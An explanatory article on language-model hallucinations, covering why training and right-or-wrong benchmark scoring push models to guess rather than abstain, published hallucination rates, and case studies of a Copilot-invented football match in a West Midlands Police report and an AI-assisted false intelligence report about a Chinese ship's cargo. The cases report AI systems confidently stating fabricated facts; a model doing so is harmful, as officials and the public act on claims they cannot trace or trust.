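# False claims invented by language models and the decisions, alarms and public reactions they cause

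## What a hallucination is and how it becomes a public claim

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude and other chatbots run on such models. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that appears as fact in a language model's output. Many hallucinations are seen only by the person using the chatbot. Others have appeared in police reports, court rulings, research papers and news alerts, where readers believed them and sometimes acted on them, often without knowing that a machine had written them.

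### How a model writes, and why fluent text can be false

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that may be a whole word or only a few letters. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

Developers build a model in two stages. During pretraining, they produce a base model by adjusting its internal numbers until its probabilities fit a very large body of text. During post-training, they use examples and feedback to turn it into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and makes fewer errors. Neither stage gives the model a list of facts to consult before it writes. Many chatbots can now search the web and answer from the pages they retrieve, which is called grounding, but they still write those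 answers token by token.

A language model reproduces grammar, tone and the layout of a citation almost perfectly because they recur millions of times in its training text. A little-known person's birthday may appear there once or never, but the model can still supply a date because it has learned what a birthday looks like. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible title, but none had the right title or year. One gave the university as Harvard and another as MIT, though Kalai earned the degree at Carnegie Mellon.

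"Hallucination" is the usual term, but it has critics. In medicine it means a perception without any external stimulus. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) points out that a model's output is instead made-up content given in reply to a question. Some writers therefore prefer "confabulation", the clinical word for when some patients with memory disorders fill a gap with an invented memory, without intending to deceive. Others propose "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. That word describes the process well, because the model produces true and false sentences by the same calculation.

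### Invention, misreading, repetition and deceit

News reports about "AI errors" often lump together falsehoods with quite different origins, and the difference matters to anyone who has to trace one.

In the central case, a model invents a claim that has no source. The dissertation titles are an example, because no document contains them and a search for the original finds nothing. That failed search is often the best evidence that a model produced the claim.

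A model can also misread a real document and produce output that contradicts it. Researchers call this an intrinsic hallucination and reserve "extrinsic" for output that conflicts with the training data or with reality. In Cossio's example, an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a summary of the article states that the agency rejected the vaccine. A reader who checks that the cited article exists but doesn't read it will miss the error.

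A model can also repeat a falsehood that people wrote first. Large bodies of training text contain errors, rumours and conspiracy theories, and Kalai and colleagues list this as a separate cause, which they call "garbage in, garbage out". A chatbot can also retrieve a false web page and summarise it accurately. In these cases a search does find a source for the claim, but the source is wrong.

Finally, a person can use a model to deceive. If someone asks for a fake news article and gets one, the output is false, but it is not a hallucination, because the model did what the user asked. Outsiders can find it hard to tell deliberate deception from hallucination, since a person caught with a fabricated document has a motive to blame the software.

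### The statistical cause

Why does training produce inventions at all? Kalai and colleagues answer with a comparison between writing and judging. Suppose a program only had to look at a statement and decide whether it was valid. They call this the Is-It-Valid problem and test it on a mixture, half of it valid statements and half random errors. Any language model can do this job: compute the probability that the model gives to the statement, and label it valid if the probability exceeds one divided by the number of possible errors. Writing is at least as hard as judging in this sense, and they prove the following bound:

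error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false. The fraction is tiny for a question such as a birthday, which has 364 wrong answers for each right one. The last term, δ, concerns calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. It is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often they appear in the training text. Pretraining tends to shrink δ, because while the gap remains, scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down would fit the text better. So a base model that cannot tell true statements of some type from false ones will write false ones.

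Birthdays are the standard example because no pattern connects a person to a date. A model can learn to spell from thousands of examples, but it can't work out one person's birthday from thousands of others. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already shown that, for such arbitrary facts, a calibrated model must hallucinate at a certain rate, regardless of its architecture or the quality of its data. The 2025 paper extends the result to models that are asked questions and may answer "I don't know".

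The hallucination rate depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training text. In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. A model could memorise a birthday after one exposure, but the facts seen once are used to estimate how many were never seen. Alan Turing devised this estimate. When one draws samples from a large population, the share of samples that have turned up exactly once approximates the chance that the next draw will be something new.

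Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of somebody's birthday, and 20 million of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then about one in five birthday questions drawn from the same population will concern a person whose birthday the training text never gave. Nothing in the text favors any of the 365 dates for that person. A base model that gives a date as often as the training text does will be right once in 365 times on these questions, so it will get nearly all of them wrong.

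The exact theorem subtracts some corrections. With *s* for the share of facts seen once and *N* for the number of training examples, it gives for birthdays

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

with a probability of at least 99%. For 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the corrections take off about half a percentage point and one and a half points, which leaves a floor of 18%. With only one million examples the floor would fall below 8%. The round figure of 20% is therefore the limit for very large training sets, which is the situation of commercial models. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated method exists whose error rate is hardly higher than *s*, so nobody can push the floor up much by a cleverer proof.

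The result rests on strong assumptions:

- Each question has a single correct answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others.
- There is one way to write each answer.
- The training text contains no errors.
- Users' questions follow the same distribution as the training examples.
- The model is well calibrated.

According to the paper, dropping the middle three assumptions makes matters worse, since real text contains mistakes and real users ask unexpected things. The first assumption is more restrictive, because many facts are partly predictable from others, and the floor does not apply to those. *Innovation: An Almost Characterization of Hallucination* (2026) also describes a philosophical limit of the older framework, which has no notion of truth apart from the documents. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates when it produces a statement absent from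 Wikipedia, and a false sentence copied from Wikipedia counts as a fact. The theory therefore explains how models invent claims but does little to explain how they repeat false ones.

Hallucinations can also have causes other than rarity. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", although the question contained all the information needed. The model received the word as chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

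Calibration is the assumption that matters most for finished products. Kalai and colleagues insist that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A system that used a database of questions and a calculator, and answered "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, though it would be badly calibrated in their sense. Cossio holds that hallucination is inevitable for every computable model, citing a proof that for any such model one can construct a set of correct answers that the model fails to match. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The proof allows exactly one correct output for each input, so declining to answer normally counts as failure. It shows that no model can answer everything correctly, but a model could still decline to answer instead of hallucinating.

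Finished assistants still guess after developers have tried to train them not to. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so on those nine a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. They therefore propose scoring rules that reward abstention. Their claim that this marking is the main reason hallucinations survive is plausible, but they did not test it by experiment.

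### How often current models hallucinate

Published hallucination rates for leading models in 2026 range from 2% to over 70%, mostly because they use different numerators and denominators.

The testing company Artificial Analysis asks models hard factual questions about business, law, health, the humanities, science and software. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version of the test it introduced in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. It declines to answer or gives a partial answer to the other 9% or so.

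Artificial Analysis uses "hallucination rate" for a different quantity, wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. For Fable 5.2 that is roughly 12 out of 21, or 57%. This means that when the model does not give the right answer, it gives a wrong one somewhat more often than it declines to answer. Without the definition, readers could take the figure to mean that most of the model's answers were false. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B is close behind at 8%, although its name suggests it has only 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. A model can have a low rate without knowing much if it usually declines to answer when it does not know.

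A newer model can answer more questions correctly than its predecessor but also give more wrong answers when it should decline to answer. On the test's earlier version, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% right, the highest accuracy it had measured up to then. The hallucination rate was 72.6%, up from 63.6% for the preceding Fable 5. The additional right and wrong answers cancelled out, so the net score did not change.

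These questions are deliberately hard. Figures for ordinary use are scarcer, but OpenAI published some for its GPT-5 generation in 2025, taken from real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on. The model gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong, and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major false claim, compared with 22% for the older model o3. All of these models are now out of date, but at a rate of 4.8%, a million responses would include 48,000 with a major false claim.

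The public record is less clear for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch announcement. The hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first copies, fell to 2% a few hours later, and then returned to 4.2%. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol changed at the same times, from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI attributed changes in its launch figures to ordinary variation between test runs and to corrections. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the accompanying technical document did not even give the number of test items. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one test, which uses conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and warns that error rates on it should be far higher than in normal use. It is unclear whether the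 4.2% comes from that test. Astra improves on Sol in every version of the figures, so the improvement deserves more trust than the absolute rate.

Progress also differs by type of error, so a good result on one kind of hallucination is weak evidence about another. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models, mostly smaller or older than the current leaders, on whether the software packages they name exist. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions referred to packages that do not exist, and the best model's rate was about the same as that of the best model of 2024. GPT-5.4-mini had the worst rate per mention but the best rate per response, because it refused almost a third of the prompts. By contrast, a Stanford study that Vladimir Gubailovsky describes in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* found that the newest models hardly ever invent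 references to scholarly works. The company Vectara tests for misreading by checking summaries against the documents they summarise. The website CodingFleet lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 12.0% and GPT-5.5 at 9.3% on Vectara's leaderboard, although the same Claude model came second on an earlier round of the Artificial Analysis net score.

### From output to consequence

A false sentence in a chat window has little effect until someone uses it. The path to a public consequence has six steps: generation, adoption, loss of origin, circulation, response and correction. The following example is invented, including the town and product.

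An engineer in a town's water department asks a chatbot about the safety record of a pipe sealant. The model replies that a national agency recalled the sealant in March 2024 after tests in two cities found lead. There was no recall. This stage, generation, is when the error is easiest to catch, because the engineer can quickly check the agency's list of recalls online.

The engineer does not check the answer, which gives a month, an agency and two cities, as a real record would. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. The engineer adopts the claim by putting it in a memo as their own finding, which gives it the backing of the town's water department.

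The memo presents the sentence under the town's letterhead, without mentioning the chatbot or the notice below the sentence in the chat window that the software can make mistakes. Copying and pasting is usually enough to cause this loss of origin. A colleague who would have doubted the claim from a chatbot has little reason to doubt it from an engineer. The memo also omits the question the engineer typed, the name of the model and whether it searched the web, so the claim has lost its provenance, the record of where it came from.

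The claim then spreads as the mayor's office forwards the memo to the schools, the local newspaper reports on "town documents", and a parents' group quotes the newspaper. Anyone who looks into it finds three sources that agree, but all three go back to one sentence. The claim has now become a false narrative, an untrue account that others repeat or act on. A chatbot with web search may find the newspaper article and cite it with a working link. The chatbot is then repeating a false source rather than inventing a claim, and its answer will look properly grounded to the next person who asks.

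The schools shut off their taps and buy bottled water, the council cancels its contract with the supplier, and parents protest outside the town hall. Each of these is a response, meaning something people do because they believe the statement. If a laboratory had reported clean water the evening before the schools shut off their taps, the case would have been a near miss.

The correction starts when the manufacturer asks for the recall number and the agency has none. The town has to trace the claim from the newspaper to the mayor's office, then to the memo, and finally to the engineer, who opens the old chat and finds the sentence. A note in the memo naming the chatbot would have made most of this tracing unnecessary. The newspaper prints a correction, but the contract is lost and the parents' posts stay online.

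Real cases do not always follow this order. The engineer might have responded at once by closing a valve, before anyone else had heard the claim. An agent, which is a language model that can also take actions such as filling in web forms, could have cancelled the sealant order itself, before any person had a chance to adopt or doubt the statement.

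## The invented football match in a British police report

On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, played Maccabi Tel Aviv of Israel in the Europa League, a European club competition. Three weeks earlier, the city's Safety Advisory Group had barred Maccabi's supporters from the match on the recommendation of West Midlands Police. After an outcry, the police set out their reasons in a written report. According to that report, Maccabi had last played in the United Kingdom on 9 November 2023, against the London club West Ham United. No such match took place. A member of the force's staff had got the claim from Microsoft Copilot, though the chief constable twice denied to MPs that AI was the source.

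### How the police came to recommend a ban

A Safety Advisory Group advises an English council on safety conditions for events at sports grounds. Birmingham's group included city councillors and took evidence from the police. The council was formally responsible for the decision, but the police were its "main driver", according to *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the Home Affairs Committee, the MPs who scrutinise Britain's interior ministry.

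The force had good reason to expect trouble. Israeli teams had met protests around Europe during the war in Gaza. In early September the force received high-confidence intelligence of a call among some people in Birmingham to "arm themselves" before the match. It also wanted to avoid a repeat of 2023, when it dealt with serious disorder by visiting Legia Warsaw fans. In November 2024, violence had broken out in Amsterdam around Maccabi's match against Ajax. The Dutch accounts broadly agree that some Maccabi fans caused disorder first and that some local people then responded with violence.

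In a large British police operation, a gold commander sets the strategy and a silver commander turns it into a plan. At first the gold and silver commanders intended to admit the Maccabi fans. On 1 October 2025 officers held a video call with the Dutch police, who said they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. The force changed its position after that call and reading official Dutch reports.

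The silver commander briefed the Safety Advisory Group on 7 October. The next day the gold commander wrote to recommend that the group review the attendance of away supporters. Some people had challenged the idea, and on 9 October the group's chair asked the police for a "slightly more clear rationale". The gold commander replied on 10 October with a letter about the violence in Amsterdam. On 16 October, after another police briefing, the group decided on the ban, and its chair advised Aston Villa to cut Maccabi's ticket allocation to zero.

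The prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the ban "the wrong decision" the same day. The group arranged to meet again on 24 October, and its chair asked the police to put their information and intelligence in writing. The West Ham match appears in the silver commander's report for that meeting. The ban stayed in place.

### From a Copilot search to a police report

Craig Guildford (2026), then the chief constable, described in a letter to the committee how the match got into the report. On 5 September 2025 the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to research the last time Maccabi had played in the UK. The silver commander received Copilot's answer by email the same day and noted it in the operation's plan. The intelligence manager presented it at the first meeting of the gold group on 17 September. It then went into the report for the Safety Advisory Group, dated 23 October, almost seven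 weeks after the search.

Guildford told MPs that the force's dedicated football officer first looked for the same information in a system where football officers across the country file intelligence on previous games, the news site JOE reported. That search found nothing relevant, so the officer turned to Google. The empty result should have been a warning, because a London club's match against an Israeli team in November 2023, a month after the war in Gaza began, would have needed a large police operation and would almost certainly have appeared in police records.

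Neither Guildford's letter nor the inspectorate's includes the wording of the query or Copilot's full answer, so it is impossible to tell whether the model invented the match outright or garbled something on a web page it had retrieved. The result looks like a typical hallucination, with a plausible opponent, competition, stage and exact date.

The intelligence manager could have checked the claim against a published list of fixtures before sending the email, as could the silver commander before copying it into the plan and the officers at the gold meeting before accepting it. The force also had a dedicated intelligence structure whose job included validating such material. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary and head of the body that inspects police forces, found in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) that some of the police report's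 contents had never passed through that structure. The bronze commander for intelligence had no part in preparing the report, but someone at the most senior level of the force approved it.

The Safety Advisory Group was the last body that could have caught the error. Its chair had asked for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The Home Affairs Committee criticised the group for not challenging the police enough, but acknowledged that its members would not have wanted to second-guess a partner organisation. The members had no way of knowing that a chatbot was involved, and nothing in the police report, written by a senior officer, distinguished the claim about West Ham from the rest.

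### Three explanations in six weeks

The first public doubts concerned Amsterdam. In late November 2025 *The Sunday Times*, which had obtained the report, reported that the Dutch police denied several of its claims. On 1 December Lord Mann, the government's independent adviser on antisemitism, told the committee that the West Ham match had never happened. This was nearly three months after the Copilot search and more than three weeks after the match at Villa Park.

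Guildford, who gave evidence at the same session, accepted that the match was fictitious. He attributed it to "social media scraping" (the automated collection of posts) and denied that it came from an AI search. The website Commsrisk quotes him as saying, "No, not at all. We do a very comprehensive assessment."

The committee called Guildford back on 6 January 2026, and he gave a different explanation. "We do not use AI," he said, adding that officers had "basically Googled" the date of Maccabi's last visit. Google places AI-written summaries above many search results, so the committee's chair, Dame Karen Bradley, asked whether he meant Google's AI function. Guildford replied that he had been told it was just a Google search.

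He had also told Cooke's inspectors that the force used no AI tools to prepare the report. Another interviewee contradicted him, telling the inspectors "in clear terms" that the match came from a Copilot search and calling it "an AI hallucination".

Guildford wrote to the committee on 12 January to correct his evidence, saying he had learned on Friday 9 January that the intelligence manager had used Copilot. The admission became public on 14 January. According to Radio Royal, he offered a "profound apology" and said that his earlier belief was "honestly held" and that he had not intended to mislead. The Google search he had described to Parliament did take place, but the football officer ran it, and the invented match came from the intelligence manager's separate Copilot search.

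The Home Affairs Committee accepted that Guildford had not misled it intentionally. It found that by 6 January people inside the force had told colleagues about the use of AI, but that nobody had told Guildford before he testified. MPs had asked him specifically about AI on 1 December, and the committee thought his failure to find out in the five weeks that followed showed "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

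Microsoft responded that Copilot combines information from several web sources into one answer with linked citations, tells users they are dealing with an AI system and encourages them to review the sources. This in effect leaves the checking to users. Microsoft's description of how the product is meant to work is fair, but the published findings do not mention whether Copilot's answer on 5 September had any links or, if it did, whether they led to anything about a West Ham match.

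### The other errors

Cooke's team examined about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people before he reported to the home secretary on 14 January. He listed eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October, seven of them about Amsterdam.

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200; the force's own record of their briefing has about 2,000 |
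| More than 200 of the travelling fans had links to the Israeli army | The force had run several sources together and stated the result as fact |
| Some 500 to 600 fans intentionally targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official Dutch reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They committed serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions a single assault on one driver; people also damaged other taxis and scooters |
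| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter went into a canal, apparently thrown by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

All seven errors about Amsterdam make the disorder look worse or make Maccabi's fans look more responsible for it. The claim about the river presents a victim as an attacker. Cooke concluded that the force had shown confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. The West Ham sentence, as he quotes it, differs from these errors because it reports a match but no violence.

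Some of the Amsterdam errors also came from Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that "some of the key claims" about the disorder came from a Copilot query. According to the committee, an AI search also supplied some of the material in the gold commander's letter of 10 October. That letter included the claims that people had ended up in the river and that the disorder was "well organised and targeted towards Muslim communities". The committee does not identify which statements came from Copilot, so readers cannot tell from its report how many of the eight errors began with a model.

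At least one of the errors, the figure of 5,000 officers, probably did not come from a language model. Guildford told the committee that it was a "professional assumption". The Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers to the force, but as the number deployed in Paris for a match of the Israeli national team. If so, someone attached a real figure to the wrong city, which is the same kind of mistake a language model makes when it misreads a document.

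No reliable record existed to settle the matter. The officer who spoke to the Dutch police took notes by hand, turned them into an email eight days later and did not keep the originals. The force had therefore lost the provenance of both its human intelligence and the Copilot answer.

The errors also spread beyond the council's meeting. One officer told the inspectors that the force had taken its main media messages from the silver commander's report. In a video for the officers who would police the match, the silver commander said that the decisions were "specifically regarding the behaviour of travelling Maccabi fans" and did not mention, in that passage, the threat to those fans. Cooke judged this to be carelessness rather than deliberate distortion.

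### Did the invented match cause the ban?

The invented match is very unlikely to have led to the ban, because the Safety Advisory Group decided on the ban on 16 October and received the report containing the match a week later. Cooke reviewed recordings of the group's meetings on 7 and 16 October. He found the silver commander's first briefing materially accurate, apart from one discrepancy about burning flags. The second briefing contained neither the errors in the 10 October letter nor the additional errors that later appeared in the report.

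The commanders who recommended the ban had known about the match since September, so it could still have swayed them. But they kept planning to admit the fans for weeks afterward. They changed their minds after the call with the Dutch police, and the Home Affairs Committee calls the force's assessment of events in Amsterdam the "tipping point". If anything, a quiet match in London two years earlier would have been a reason to let the fans come.

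The Independent Office for Police Conduct, or IOPC, which investigates complaints against the police in England and Wales, stated in an update of August 2026 that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". This seems to conflict with Cooke's dates unless the meeting of 24 October counts as a second decision. It arguably does, because the group's chair had described the meeting as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and the group could have lifted the ban. In practice little was left to decide, because Maccabi had announced on about 20 October that it would decline any tickets even if the group reversed its decision. The club feared for its supporters' safety.

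Copilot's statements about Amsterdam may have influenced the ban more than the invented match did. The force wrote its letter of 10 October in answer to the chair's direct request for reasons, and the chair received it six days before the ban. The briefing on 16 October did not repeat the letter's errors, but Cooke pointed out that those errors would have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation. However, the force already favoured a ban when the chair asked for its reasons. The Dutch police also confirmed their remark about never wanting Maccabi back, though they added that they had meant the clashes between both sides and not only the conduct of Maccabi's fans. The committee does not date the query about Amsterdam, so it is unclear whether Copilot's answers helped to form the commanders' view or were only used to support it. The answers probably made the case for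 a ban look stronger than it was, but nothing published shows that the group would have decided otherwise without them.

Critics made the more serious accusation that the force had chosen a conclusion first and then looked for evidence. The Board of Deputies and the Jewish Leadership Council made this charge in a joint statement, *Jewish leaders welcome Home Secretary’s statement*, citing the inspectorate's findings. The Home Affairs Committee partly agreed, writing that "evidence was selected partially in order to justify the ban". The timing of the documents is also some evidence for the charge, since the police supplied their longest and least accurate account a week after the decision.

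But the West Ham match is weak evidence for this accusation. The intelligence manager ran the search on 5 September, when the force still expected to admit the fans, and checking when a club last visited is routine. The invented match looks like an ordinary mistake that nobody caught. The Amsterdam claims support the accusation better, because they all err in the same direction and several contradict official Dutch reports that the force had assessed.

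The force always said that it had acted for public safety. In the statement that Black Country Radio reported, it said it was "extremely sorry" for its mistakes but had acted without any "intent of deliberate distortion or discrimination". The official findings largely support this. Cooke accepted that the force had recognised a high-risk match and had at first wanted to accommodate Maccabi's supporters. He found no evidence that antisemitism had played any part in its recommendation, or that political interference or malign intent had influenced individual officers. The committee also saw no evidence of a conspiracy, but it would not rule out that political pressure had played a part in the decision.

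Some of the criticism was inaccurate. Press reports quoted the minutes of 7 October to suggest that the police had recommended a ban in the "absence of intelligence". Guildford pointed out that the silver commander had used those words about Aston Villa's own fans, who had caused no significant disorder for at least four years. Cooke also complained that media reports conflated different pieces of evidence.

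The defence is weaker on the threat from local people. The force had intelligence about calls to take up arms against the visitors, yet it told the committee in November that the main risks were public disorder, protest and violence involving Maccabi's own supporters. It could reasonably have argued for keeping the fans away because it might not be able to protect them. Such a ban would also have been controversial, but it would not have depended on anything Copilot wrote.

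### The damage to trust, and what followed

The invented match did far more harm to the force's credibility than it had done to Maccabi's supporters. The dispute over Amsterdam was one police force's word against another's, and Guildford could suggest, as he did on 1 December, that politicians had pressured the Dutch police to change their account. But whether the match had taken place was a simple question of fact. Once Lord Mann had raised it, the force had to explain how a fictitious event had got into an intelligence document, and its first two explanations were wrong.

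The invented match was only one cause of the collapse in confidence. The force had not consulted Birmingham's Jewish community before recommending the ban, although the Community Security Trust, a Jewish charity, had warned that its representative did not speak for local people. An assistant chief constable, Mike O'Hara, told MPs that local Jewish representatives had supported the ban. This was untrue, and he later apologised. With the discarded notes and the seven errors about Amsterdam as well, the force would have been in serious difficulty even if nobody had used Copilot.

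On 14 January the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament that she no longer had confidence in Guildford. She had no power to dismiss him, and the government later announced that it would restore that power to home secretaries. Guildford retired on 16 January. He blamed a "political and media frenzy" that had become "detrimental" to the force, as quoted in *IOPC will not rule out conduct investigations* (Jacques, 2026). He received £57,800 on leaving, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure*.

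The force has since blocked all access to Copilot, the broadcaster LBC reported in February. The intelligence manager had used it without authorisation. A member of the committee told the House of Commons on 26 February that the force had been considering the use of AI at the time but had not yet approved it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The member called it "extraordinary" that nobody had cross-checked the information, "whether from AI or elsewhere". A ban on Copilot solves only part of that problem, because it would have kept the West Ham match out of the report but not the figure of 5,000 officers.

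The IOPC opened an investigation on 19 January. The force referred a senior officer and a staff member over its use of AI, according to GB News' *Police chief who retired over Israeli fan ban faces investigation*, and the police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force, referred Guildford. By August the IOPC had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence and notified five people that it was investigating their conduct. It saw an indication that three of them, Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member, might have committed gross misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford's case concerns whether he ensured proper scrutiny of the report. The IOPC said that such notices do not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

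Guildford's successor, Scott Green, has made repairing relations with Jewish communities a priority, and apologised to them when he took over. He repeated the apology on 6 December 2026, thirteen months after the match, at a Board of Deputies meeting at Villa Park. Sugarman (2026), in *Board of Deputies holds plenary at Villa Park*, reports that Green called the meeting "an important occasion of reconciliation and friendship" and said the force was still working to regain the trust of Jewish communities.

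## The false intelligence report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that the US military had come close to boarding a Chinese ship because of a mistake a chatbot made that spring, during the US war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) relies on four unnamed people and is the source of almost everything the public knows about the case. The case is therefore much harder to check than the West Midlands Police report on the invented football match, for which letters and official findings are public.

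### From a cargo list to aircraft in the air

The analyst behind the intelligence report worked for US Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's elite units. Intelligence on the ship's cargo list came from the command's Pacific branch, according to TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*. The analyst asked a chatbot about this intelligence. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the chatbot combined publicly available information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

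The analyst did not notice the error and used AI again, this time to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Commanders accepted the report and began preparing to intercept the ship. Passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) show that not all of CNN's sources vouched for every detail of the operation.

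| Claim | Who told CNN |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two and another source |
| The intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |

Just before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the intelligence report and found that an AI chatbot had helped generate it and had got the ship's cargo wrong. They halted the operation, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

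It is unclear whether the chatbot added an item that was not on the manifest, misread one that was, or mistook an ordinary product for a weapon part. The last is possible because a manifest rarely explains what goods are for, and many parts useful to a nuclear programme, such as vacuum pumps and high-strength metal tubes, also have civilian uses. That mistake would be a bad inference more than an invention, and human analysts have made it too. In 2002 most US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had ordered aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, when it wanted them for rockets.

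Brittiney V (2026) argues in a newsletter, *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, that words such as "Iran" and "nuclear" pushed the model towards the most dramatic explanation. That is possible, but the newsletter includes no evidence of what the analyst typed.

### Why the second use of the tool mattered

The second use of AI hid the claim's origin without anyone having to retype it. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Officials learned about the chatbot only when they examined the document closely, so the document very likely did not disclose the chatbot's role in any obvious way.

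The officers who prepared the boarding may have had only the document to rely on. Special Operations Command Pacific covers Asia and the Pacific, while Central Command, a separate headquarters, runs US forces in the Middle East. If the analyst worked for the Pacific branch, which is one of the bodies CNN asked for comment, those officers may never have spoken to the analyst.

It is less certain that the formatting also removed signs of doubt, because the chatbot's first answer is not public. Chatbots often hedge with phrases such as "consistent with" or "may indicate", and a rewrite in the flat style of an official report can easily drop them. If the first answer had no such phrases, the format only made it seem more authoritative.

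US intelligence agencies have published rules meant to show readers where information came from and how uncertain it is. The main one is Intelligence Community Directive 203, on analytic standards, which the Director of National Intelligence revised in 2015. It requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, and to explain what they are unsure of. They must also separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements, and consider alternative explanations.

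The directive defines seven degrees of likelihood. "Likely", for example, means a chance of 55–80%, and "almost certain" means 95–99%. Confidence instead describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. In the 2013 edition of the US military's manual *Joint Intelligence*, high confidence requires well-corroborated information from proven sources, while low confidence goes with uncorroborated information and many assumptions.

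Under a companion rule, Directive 206, analysts cite each source in a note and describe anything that affects its reliability, such as the age of the information, how directly the source knew the facts, or a motive to mislead.

An intelligence report on the ship that followed these rules might have put the chance of a nuclear cargo at "roughly even". In a separate sentence, the analyst could have expressed low confidence because the judgement rested on one cargo list and a chatbot's reading of it. A commander who read this would probably have had someone recheck the list before sending aircraft. The report would have listed the chatbot as part of the method, since the sources were the cargo information and the intercepts. Directive 203 covers methods as well as sources, so an analyst arguably has to disclose a chatbot's role, although the 2015 revision came seven years before ChatGPT.

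These rules might not have stopped the error. Directive 203 lets analysts adapt the standards to a product's purpose and deadline, and an urgent wartime warning may be very short. It is unclear whether the ship report had a source description or a confidence level. Even if it did, they would have proved little, because a language model that has learned the format can write a plausible source description. An analyst who writes the description by hand has to reopen the manifest, and may then notice that it does not support the claim. Because the tool did the formatting, the analyst did not have that opportunity.

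### What remains unknown

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. It also did not say where the ship was headed, as the news agency AFP noted in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026). The published accounts refer only to "a nuclear weapons program", although many readers will have assumed that the supposed weapon parts were for Iran.

The chatbot is also unidentified, and could have been a commercial product or a government system, according to *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026). A former senior US official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". But the difference matters, because typing classified intelligence into an ordinary commercial chatbot would also have been a security breach. If it was a government system, other analysts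 may have been getting similar answers from it.

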